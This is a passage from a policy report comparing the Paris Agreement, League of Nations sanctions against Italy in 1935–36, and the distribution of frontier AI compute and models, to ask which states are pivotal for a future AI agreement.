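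The falling price of clean energy is another possible explanation for why other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement. If cutting emissions also gives a country cleaner air and cheaper power, it has a reason to continue whatever the United States does, and membership costs it nothing extra. Kyoto's design might then also have kept its members if governments had tried it twenty years later. We cannot tell from the two treaties alone, because the design and the price changed together. Paris's low demands probably explain why no other country left, while cheaper energy explains more of why emissions grew more slowly.

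An agreement that requires little of its members may still achieve something. Before Paris the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, compared with 2.8°C under the policies of 2025. Part of that improvement comes from solar panels and part from better projection methods. The UN Environment Programme also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but a government may adopt a policy for reasons unrelated to the agreement and then list it in a pledge. Pickering and colleagues give one reason to credit the agreement with some of the change. Before committing themselves in 2015, the large economies wanted assurance about what the others would do, and the United States had made separate deals with China and India to get it.

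Governments could write an AI agreement in the same way, with each announcing its own limits on the systems its companies build. Such an agreement would probably keep its members easily. But modest pledges help the climate because every tonne cut reduces the total, and they would help much less against a danger that comes from the single most capable system.

The Paris Agreement is failing to meet its own goal. The UN Environment Programme said in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C, and that even the most ambitious path now peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C. The United States emits roughly 6 billion tonnes a year. If that did not change, other countries would have to cut their emissions by about 50 per cent by 2035 to reach the same world total as 45 per cent cuts by all countries, including the United States. That is harder, but it does not clearly make the United States pivotal.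 Current pledges amount to less than a third of the cuts needed in either case, so on present plans the goal would be out of reach even if the United States returned.

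## Sanctions that needed an outsider's oil: the League of Nations

Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, members agreed to cut off all trade and financial relations at once with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. They also agreed to stop the aggressor's dealings with people in countries outside the League. But they had no authority over American exporters, so they could stop American trade with the aggressor only by persuading Washington or blockading the aggressor's ports.

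The United States had accepted none of these duties. After the Senate refused its consent, the country signed a separate peace treaty with Germany in 1921. The Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* quotes a clause of that treaty under which the Covenant does not bind the United States.

An embargo hurts only if the target cannot buy the product elsewhere. Suppose League members supply 90 per cent of a country's oil and then stop. If an outsider has enough spare oil to fill the gap, the target pays more and carries on, so enforcement depends on the outsider. The outsider's importance depends on how much more oil it could sell, rather than on its past share of the market.

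### What the League banned and what it left out

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, when both were members of the League. A committee of member governments then agreed on sanctions. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, reproduces the texts and some of the debates.

| Date agreed | Measure |
|---|---|
| 11 October 1935 | No arms exports to Italy; members lift their bans on arms for Ethiopia |
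| 14 October | No loans or credit for the Italian government, companies or residents |
| 19 October | No imports from Italy, except gold and silver |
| 19 October | No exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, nickel, tin and several other metals |
| 6 November | An embargo on oil, coal, iron and steel, in principle only, with no starting date |

The trade bans took effect on 18 November. By the end of January 1936, 50 governments had reported that their arms ban was in force, and 44 had reported that they had stopped importing Italian goods. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May, and the League decided on 4 July to end the sanctions.

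The list banned members from selling Italy iron ore but, oddly, not steel. Spain's delegate complained that this would only put Italian foundry workers out of work. The French delegate, Coulondre, replied that Italy would have to pay more for steel than for ore, so the ban would drain its money. He said an embargo on steel or oil would fail because League members did not control the supply.

Canada's delegate, Riddell, proposed accepting the wider embargo in principle and starting it once it could be effective. Coulondre took this to mean that producers outside the League had to join first. Chile's delegate objected that announcing an embargo members could not enforce would encourage outsiders to sell more. Belgium's delegate warned that Italy would use the delay to build up stocks.

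Italy did buy more oil from outside the League. According to Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia*, American oil exports to Italy and its African colonies rose from about 348,000 barrels in the last five months of 1934 to 2.7 million in the same months of 1935. At about seven barrels to the tonne, the December 1935 shipments alone equalled about half of Italy's monthly consumption.

### The experts' report of February 1936

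In January 1936 the committee asked experts from eleven countries whether an oil embargo would work. They reported on 12 February that Italy had used about 3.5 million tonnes of oil in 1935, had enough in stock for two and a half to three months, and probably had another half-month's supply at sea. A universal embargo would therefore take about three to three and a half months to become fully effective.

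The United States supplied only 6.6 per cent of Italy's oil between 1931 and 1934. All the other important exporters were League members or their territories, but the United States had far more oil to export than Italy needed. The experts concluded that an embargo by members would be effective if the United States held its exports to Italy at their normal pre-1935 level. Without that limit, the embargo would only make oil harder to buy and more expensive.

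The United States therefore only had to stop its companies from replacing the embargoed oil, not join the embargo itself. An embargo on advanced AI chips could depend on the same kind of restraint by a supplier outside the agreement.

The experts found a similar problem with shipping. Italy's own tankers could carry about half the oil it needed from the Gulf of Mexico, and American and German ships could carry the rest. Not all League members were reliable either. Venezuela was one of the world's two largest oil exporters, and Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva, cabled Washington that a draft of the report had mentioned the country's failure to apply the trade sanctions, until the Venezuelan representative objected.

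By the time the experts reported, an embargo was probably too late to save Addis Ababa. Even if it had started the next day, it would not have taken full effect until the second half of May, after the city fell. If it had begun with the other trade sanctions in November, it might have taken full effect around the start of March.

### Ristuccia's counterfactual: coal

Ristuccia's working paper *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* estimates what would have happened if the League had banned coal and crude oil exports to Italy from 18 November 1935. It assumes, in the League's favour, that all League members take part, that Germany sells Italy no more coal than it really did, and that the United States keeps its oil exports at a peacetime level.

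For coal, Ristuccia combined an Italian industrial census of 1937–38 with trade statistics and archival records of the state railways' stocks, and assumed that each industry needs a fixed amount of coal per unit of output.

| Coal, November 1935 to June 1936 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Normal demand | 11.0 |
| Railway stocks | 2.9 |
| Italian mines | 1.0 |
| Imports from Germany | 4.7 |
| Shortfall | 2.4 |

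Industry needed only 6.4 million of the 11.0 million tonnes, so the government could have kept factories running by rationing heating. Cutting non-industrial use by a third would have reduced the shortfall to 0.9 million tonnes. Mussolini had already stopped new construction in August 1935, which Ristuccia thinks saved about another million tonnes. The estimate also leaves out companies' own coal stocks, which Italy's trade minister later recalled as enough for about six months.

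Ristuccia concludes that Italy would have survived a coal embargo with a lower standard of living. The census describes industry two years later, but the margin is large enough that this probably matters little. The conclusion depends on coal from Germany, which had left the League. Without it, Italy would have had only 3.9 million tonnes, far less than its industry needed.

### Ristuccia's counterfactual: crude oil

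The oil estimate uses an economic model of how Italian industry responds to prices. It starts from a cost function,

c = c(w, y, k, t),

where c is the lowest cost of producing an output y, given input prices w, a stock of machinery and buildings k, and a level of technology t. The rate at which this cost rises with the price of oil equals the amount of oil that industry would buy. Ristuccia fitted the resulting demand equation to monthly data from January 1930 to December 1935, with adjustments for the season and for stockpiling before the war. The equation then predicted demand in the months of the sanctions. Italian stocks were assumed to last about two months, so industry would first run short in March 1936.

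| American crude oil supply per month | Italian response | Industrial output, March to June 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| 11,415 tonnes, the most in any month since 1929 | None | Falls by 28% |
| 11,415 tonnes | Doubles the price of oil relative to wages | Holds steady, except for a slight fall in May |
| About 2,000 tonnes, the average since 1930 | Not specified | Falls by about 80% |

Both supply figures could be called "peacetime" levels, but Italy would have been almost unharmed at one and crippled at the other. Ristuccia therefore concludes that the success of a crude oil embargo depended entirely on what the United States chose to do.

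The percentages are less certain than this conclusion. Without a price rise, the model predicts that Italy would have wanted 8,400 tonnes of crude oil in April, 31,656 in May and none in June. Demand from real factories does not swing that much from month to month. Crude was also a small part of the oil Italy bought. Customs recorded about 220,000 tonnes of crude imports in 1935, compared with the experts' estimate of 3.8 million tonnes for purchases of all oil products. The customs figures missed some crude that went to free ports, but most of what Italy bought was fuel oil.

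Crippling Italy's industry might not have stopped the invasion either. The experts estimated Italy's oil stocks at 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes at the end of 1935 and the army's use in Africa at 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. With first claim on those stocks, the army had enough for nearly two years. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The stock figures are better evidence of what the army could do, but if the remark reflects what Mussolini feared, the threat of an embargo could have had some effect before supplies ran low.

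### The version published in 2000

*The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), the published version of the paper, repeats the coal result but extends the oil analysis to refined products. According to its abstract, Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that included fuel oil and the residues left after refining. The League could have succeeded if the United States had given limited help by keeping its exports of each banned product at peacetime levels.

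The two versions support different claims because they cover different products. The working paper supports the claim that a ban on crude alone would have failed if Washington had defined "peacetime" generously. The published abstract supports the experts' 1936 view that a wider ban could have worked with American exports at normal levels. The experts' figures suggest that fuel oil made the difference. The United States had normally supplied about 20 per cent of Italy's crude but only 8.5 per cent of its fuel oil, so holding exports at those levels would have left a much larger gap in fuel oil.

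The published abstract calls this a "solitary attempt" by the League, which is misleading because the result still assumes limited American oil sales to Italy. Neither version supports the claim that an oil embargo could have worked while American companies sold Italy as much oil as it wanted.

### Whether American absence was decisive

Strang's *Collective failure* (2024) gives American supply as one reason the League imposed no oil embargo. The United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil, and its neutrality law gave President Franklin Roosevelt no power to stop exports to Italy. *Do Sanctions Work?*, The Nation's review of Nicholas Mulder's book *The Economic Weapon*, gives the American role more weight. It says Ethiopia's defeat became clear when the Senate refused to give Roosevelt that power.

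Strang's other reasons concern Britain and France. An oil embargo might have provoked Italy to attack League members, and British leaders wanted above all to avoid war with Italy. France wanted to keep Italy as an informal ally against Germany. Ristuccia, in whose model American oil is decisive, also blames the League's failure largely on the ambiguous policy of these two governments, which tried to save both the League and their friendship with Italy but failed to save either.

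The two governments' actions support this explanation. In December 1935 their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, drew up a compromise peace. According to TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6*, the aim was to make an oil sanction unnecessary. Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, proposed oil sanctions on 2 March 1936, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked them. On 6 April, Eden was still telling Parliament that the next steps on oil depended largely on another League committee, which was seeking a settlement (Hansard, 1936).

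America's absence from the League helped opponents of an oil embargo, who could argue that it would risk war and achieve nothing. But League members never tested whether the United States would cooperate. In February 1936 the Senate's foreign relations committee extended the old neutrality law without mentioning oil, according to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The Manchester Guardian, quoted in *America and Oil Sanctions*, also in Papers Past, replied that this need not be final, because a League embargo would strengthen the Americans who wanted limits. Ristuccia also believes that Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to cooperate, but calls this a personal opinion. The Senate committee's action makes that doubtful, though the League had also hesitated for months by then.

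Britain could also have closed the Suez Canal, which Italy relied on to supply its army in East Africa. Ristuccia cites a historian's account that the British Admiralty thought closure alone would force Italy to submit, and treats closure as the probable exception to the view that only military action could have changed the outcome. Britain and France ruled out closing the canal because it risked war. An oil embargo depended on the United States, but League members could probably have stopped the invasion without American help had they been willing to try.

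The sanctions that the League did impose might also have worked, but more slowly. Strang estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, and the war lasted only seven months. Baer's *Sanctions and Security* (1973) finds that members thought limited sanctions had a fair chance of working, but that political events and Ethiopia's military collapse upset their timetable.

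In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, Broadberry and Harrison (2025) reviewed three centuries of cases and concluded that sanctions work best alongside fighting power and are ineffective without it. If that is right, League members' refusal to fight would have undermined the sanctions even if the United States had held back its oil.

Britain and France might have been less afraid of Italy if the United States had belonged to the League. This is the best remaining argument that American absence mattered, and nobody can rule it out. But membership did not guarantee help. France resisted the oil embargo and Switzerland did not join the ban on Italian imports, though both were members.

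### Manchuria

Japan's seizure of Manchuria from China, which began in 1931, provides a second test. The League condemned Japan but never imposed sanctions, so there was no embargo for American trade to undermine. In October 1935 the Canadian government blamed the League's weakness partly on the absence of three great powers, presumably the United States, Germany and Japan, and also on members' unwillingness to enforce sanctions far from Europe.

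Britain and France probably held back in Manchuria both because they had less at stake there than in Europe and because acting against Japan without the American navy would have been dangerous. The absence of the United States from the League may therefore explain more about Manchuria than about Ethiopia, where Britain had a stronger navy than Italy and controlled the Suez Canal. *An Infinite Scorn* (Farrell, 2025), a master's thesis on the Ethiopian crisis, describes Manchuria as far enough away for European states to ignore.

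### What changed inside and outside the League

The Covenant entered into force without the United States, and it led members to do things they would otherwise have avoided. Dozens of governments gave up trade with a country that had not attacked them, and Spain's delegate called the loss of iron ore sales one of his country's smallest sacrifices. In Britain, much of the pressure for sanctions came from voters, and Strang reports that the cabinet expected a crushing election defeat if it refused to impose them.

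The League had little good effect on the outsiders. The United States had its own list of banned arms, which Eden suggested the League adopt, but American oil sales to Italy rose sharply. Mulder argues that the threat of sanctions did harm by pushing Germany, Japan and Italy towards self-sufficiency and conquest as protection against a future blockade. Those governments had other reasons to expand, so the threat can explain only part of what they did.

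According to UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, the League's purpose was to promote cooperation and achieve international peace and security. The League failed completely in Ethiopia, and Britain recognised the Italian annexation in April 1938.

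## Where frontier AI capability sits

The League's oil experts used trade statistics and tanker tonnages to estimate how far Italy depended on the United States. Researchers now use similar records to estimate which countries control AI, counting chips, money and finished models. China is much closer to the United States on models than on chips or money.

### Where the chips are

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, and customs records show where most of them go next. Using these records, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data,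 gives an American share of 78 per cent for the first half of 2026.

China's share is larger, about 18 per cent, when counted by number of chips, but many of its chips are slow. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform as many operations per second. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The conversion is imperfect because, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief*, chips can differ much more in how well they run a finished model than they do in raw speed.

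Customs records can also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If the 10 per cent figure left out all 660,000, China's true share would be about 15 per cent, still far below the American share.

Counts of data centres give a similar ranking but are less informative, because a small server hall counts as much as a giant one. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 largest AI sites operating or under construction in July 2026. Those 60 account for only about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute. One of China's largest, a Huawei site in Inner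 Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the United States is close to this, but it measures location rather than ownership, so it excludes a data centre that Microsoft owns in Sweden.

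Neither figure shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear, although they build some of the most capable models. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia are also missing from China's share, whether one counts by owner or by location.

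Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, though their share could grow a lot within a few years. Google and Meta, for example, use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts. A limit on frontier training would therefore apply to a minority of the world's AI chips, held by a few companies.

A treaty's members would also need to know which government can give a company orders. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland are linked to nine, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam's companies are linked to one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor location proves that a government controls the activity.

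### Money and models

American companies received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous website that cites Stanford's index. These figures leave out government money, which probably matters more in China, so the real gap is likely smaller than 23 to 1. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

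China does much better on the models themselves. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 55. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. The gap soon widened. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on a separate index run by Epoch AI, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169.

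Public rankings of AI models cover only those that outsiders can test. Anthropic has offered its most advanced model, Mythos, to selected partners, while the public gets Fable, a more limited version. A developer may also use a new model internally for months before outsiders can test it, so these rankings probably understate how far ahead the leaders are.

The rankings do agree that the United States and China are the countries that matter. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the two account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

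### Three months or seven

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so how far they trail the leading closed models is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 on a second Artificial Analysis index, which is designed for comparisons over time. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

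The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so China had reached that level even sooner.

The gap between open-weight and closed models looks larger in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

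The three-month and seven-month figures differ partly because Epoch AI published its figure before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. But Kimi might not have narrowed the cybersecurity gap much anyway. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before releasing it. A weakness like this may not show up in a general index, which averages many skills.

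The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares models on 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, which may inflate open models' scores more than those of the leading models.

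Open-weight models can be closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with American models. Its overall ability matched that of a model from December 2025, but its cybersecurity skills matched those of one from February 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the cybersecurity gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Three to seven months is a reasonable range for most purposes, but the higher figure is safer for hacking.

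A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Software developers often publish security fixes before users receive them. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. It failed to break into Chrome this way.

### The November 2026 chip rule

Chinese developers have partly made up for their shortage of chips at home by renting them abroad. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that US export controls generally permitted this, with some restrictions on the customer and the use. On 19 November a new rule began to require US licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

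*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. By Raschka's method, a model that starts two months behind and leads the open-weight field for six months ends up eight months behind. If its successor takes a year, the gap reaches fourteen months.

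Chinese chips could not soon replace the rented ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Moonshot was already short of capacity before the rule. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

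Still, fourteen months is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The US government may grant licences, smugglers may bring in more chips, and another Chinese company may release a better model while Moonshot waits. Chinese developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The chip rule does not prevent this, although American companies are trying to.

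### How close anyone else is

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a California law. By outside estimates, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were still below that threshold at the end of July 2026.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is not very high, and several governments could afford the chips needed to reach it. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Those chips would make up less than 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute.

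But crossing the line would not put a country level with Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and researchers who know how to use them. The leaders are advancing too, since the computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

Some analysts want middle powers to pool their resources and build frontier models together. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent, and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent. Together, Europe and those other countries would have 16 per cent, slightly more than China. China has come within a few months of the frontier with a smaller share than that, so a pooled project could in principle do the same.

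But those countries would have to commit nearly all of their compute, including chips owned by American companies, to one project. A project with a quarter of their compute would have 4 per cent of the world total. No pooled project has yet produced a frontier model.

A country could instead download Kimi and train it further for its own purposes. This would be cheap and leave the country only a few months behind, but it would depend on Moonshot to keep publishing new models.

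### Whether governments control the firms

In 2026 Anthropic extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models, which returned on 1 July.

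OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 around the same time to comply with the government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the government barred it from releasing the model publicly, while Lawfare describes a request.

The US government therefore needed no new law to decide who could use the most advanced American models. The episode is weaker evidence that the government could stop a company from developing them, because the restrictions applied to finished models and lasted less than three weeks. China has its own controls, including 2023 rules on generative AI that require many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public.

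The members of an AI agreement could not rely on persuading American companies to cooperate while the US government stayed out. Even if Anthropic volunteered to let a foreign institute test Mythos, Washington could forbid the testing, as it briefly did in June.

### Who is pivotal, and for how long

Whether a state is functionally pivotal depends on the regime's goal, so each measure of concentration has to be matched to a goal. Suppose the goal is to bring a certain share of the world's AI compute under the regime's rules, and each member controls the compute on its territory. A regime that included every country except the United States would cover 28 per cent of the world's AI compute, while one that included every country except China would cover 90 per cent.

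| Goal | United States | China | Another single state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a given share of AI compute | Pivotal for any share above 28% | Pivotal only above 90% | Not pivotal up to at least 82% |
| Stop anyone from building a model better than today's best | Pivotal | Pivotal if it can catch up while the ban lasts | Not pivotal unless it can catch up too |
| Keep a new ability out of downloadable models for three months | Pivotal only if its companies would publish it that soon | Pivotal only if its companies would publish it that soon | Not pivotal at present |
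| Keep it out for six months | Probably pivotal | Pivotal | Not pivotal at present |

Measured by its share of computing power, China is pivotal only if an agreement must cover almost all computing power. China matters far more if the danger comes from the single most capable model, because a ban that applied only to American companies would give Chinese companies such as Moonshot time to catch up. At the recent pace, they would need only a few months.

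China matters most for open-weight models, which people can download. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was three months behind closed models. If Chinese companies had not published their weights, the best would have been Ergo, which was six months behind. Withholding Chinese weights alone would therefore have delayed the spread of those abilities by about three months. For a longer delay, American companies such as Amazon would also have to withhold theirs.

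The American lead in compute will probably last for years. Europe 2031 projects that the United States will have about 69 per cent of the world's compute in 2031, close to its present share. China's projected share depends on growth that would be hard to achieve if Epoch AI is right about Huawei and China cannot import more chips or memory.

Control over any particular ability lasts a much shorter time. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Once a company has published a model's weights, neither its government nor a treaty can recall the copies. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would therefore need both the United States and China to join before an open-weight model had that ability, which may be only three to seven months after the first closed model did.

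## AI agreements that already lack one or both powers

No agreement today requires American or Chinese companies to withhold a model's weights or limit the training of frontier AI. Governments have nevertheless set up several arrangements on AI since 2024, and most lack one or both countries. The table shows their status in late 2026.

| Arrangement | Who is missing | Who has joined | What it requires |
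|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | China; the United States has signed but not ratified | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights; not yet in force |
| Paris AI summit statement | United States | About 60 countries, including China | Nothing binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | United States | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Cooperation on standards and access to AI |
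| Pax Silica | China | 25 signatories, including the United States | Nothing binding |
| ASEAN digital economy agreement | Both | Southeast Asian countries | Trade rules, with planned provisions on AI |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Neither, but the United States objects | All UN members | Nothing binding |
| US–China dialogue | Everyone else | The United States and China | Little in writing |

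### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024 and calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The text appears in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), from the Council of the European Union, a separate body made up of EU governments. Each party must take measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights are significantly affected by an AI system should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses. They report on their progress within two years of joining and periodically afterwards.

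The convention exempts much of what matters for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a system far more capable than any today without the convention's main rules applying until it made the system available.

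The research exemption does not cover information exchange. Parties must share useful information "as appropriate", including on risks that arise in research, and the convention encourages them to involve non-parties. It could therefore support sharing accident reports, even though it cannot limit development.

The convention lets each party choose between applying its principles to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". The United States had pressed for this choice, but even this option was more than American industry wanted. In January 2024 SIIA, a software trade association, urged US Secretary of State Antony Blinken in its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, so the concession has brought only a signature so far. The choice is also open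 to every other party, and Ukraine has said that it will use other measures.

Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles to companies. The EU declared that it would do so through its AI Act, adopted three months before the convention opened for signature. Ratification therefore changed little, if anything, for companies operating in the EU. The Helsinki Protocol on sulphur had the same problem, because its signatories had mostly made their cuts already.

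The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention still needs four more, including three from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Fifteen member countries outside the EU have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

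The convention does not legally need the United States, because those fifteen countries could bring it into force on their own. The Mine Ban Treaty gained the forty ratifications it needed and entered into force within fifteen months of opening for signature, while the AI convention had one ratification after more than two years. Some governments may be waiting to see what the United States does, but the convention doesn't require them to, so Europe is mostly responsible for the delay.

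In October 2026 the Council of Europe signed an agreement directly with an American company, Microsoft, to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). A company can sign such an agreement without waiting for its government, but the agreement covers only what the company accepts, and the US government could still overrule it.

### The Paris statement and the United Nations

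At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

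The statement created no legal duties, so the two refusals did little to weaken it. For the same reason, we can infer little from China's endorsement about what it would accept in a treaty. Refusing a declaration is mainly a sign of a government's attitude, and the United States has shown much the same attitude at the United Nations.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue where governments can discuss how to govern it. The panel's forty experts assess research but do not recommend policies. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, but no country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the panel went ahead.

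The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. The United States therefore took part in the dialogue but opposed the project, which differs from its position towards the League.

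American opposition does limited harm to a panel that summarises published research. One good assessment can inform every government, so the panel does not need each country's help. But it needs evidence, and much of the best evidence about frontier systems belongs to a few companies. The panel can closely study a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos only if the company agrees and Washington does not object.

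### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has sponsored its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Brazil, but no EU member. Fudan University (2026) reports that more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, and by mid-August there were 38 signatories.

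The ministry says WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC is a regional communications body whose members include several former Soviet states. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development, none of which would stop a member from building any AI system.

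Most of the signatories probably signed mainly for access to technology. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and on helping developing countries build their abilities. China has also promised people from those countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to Chinese state media. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

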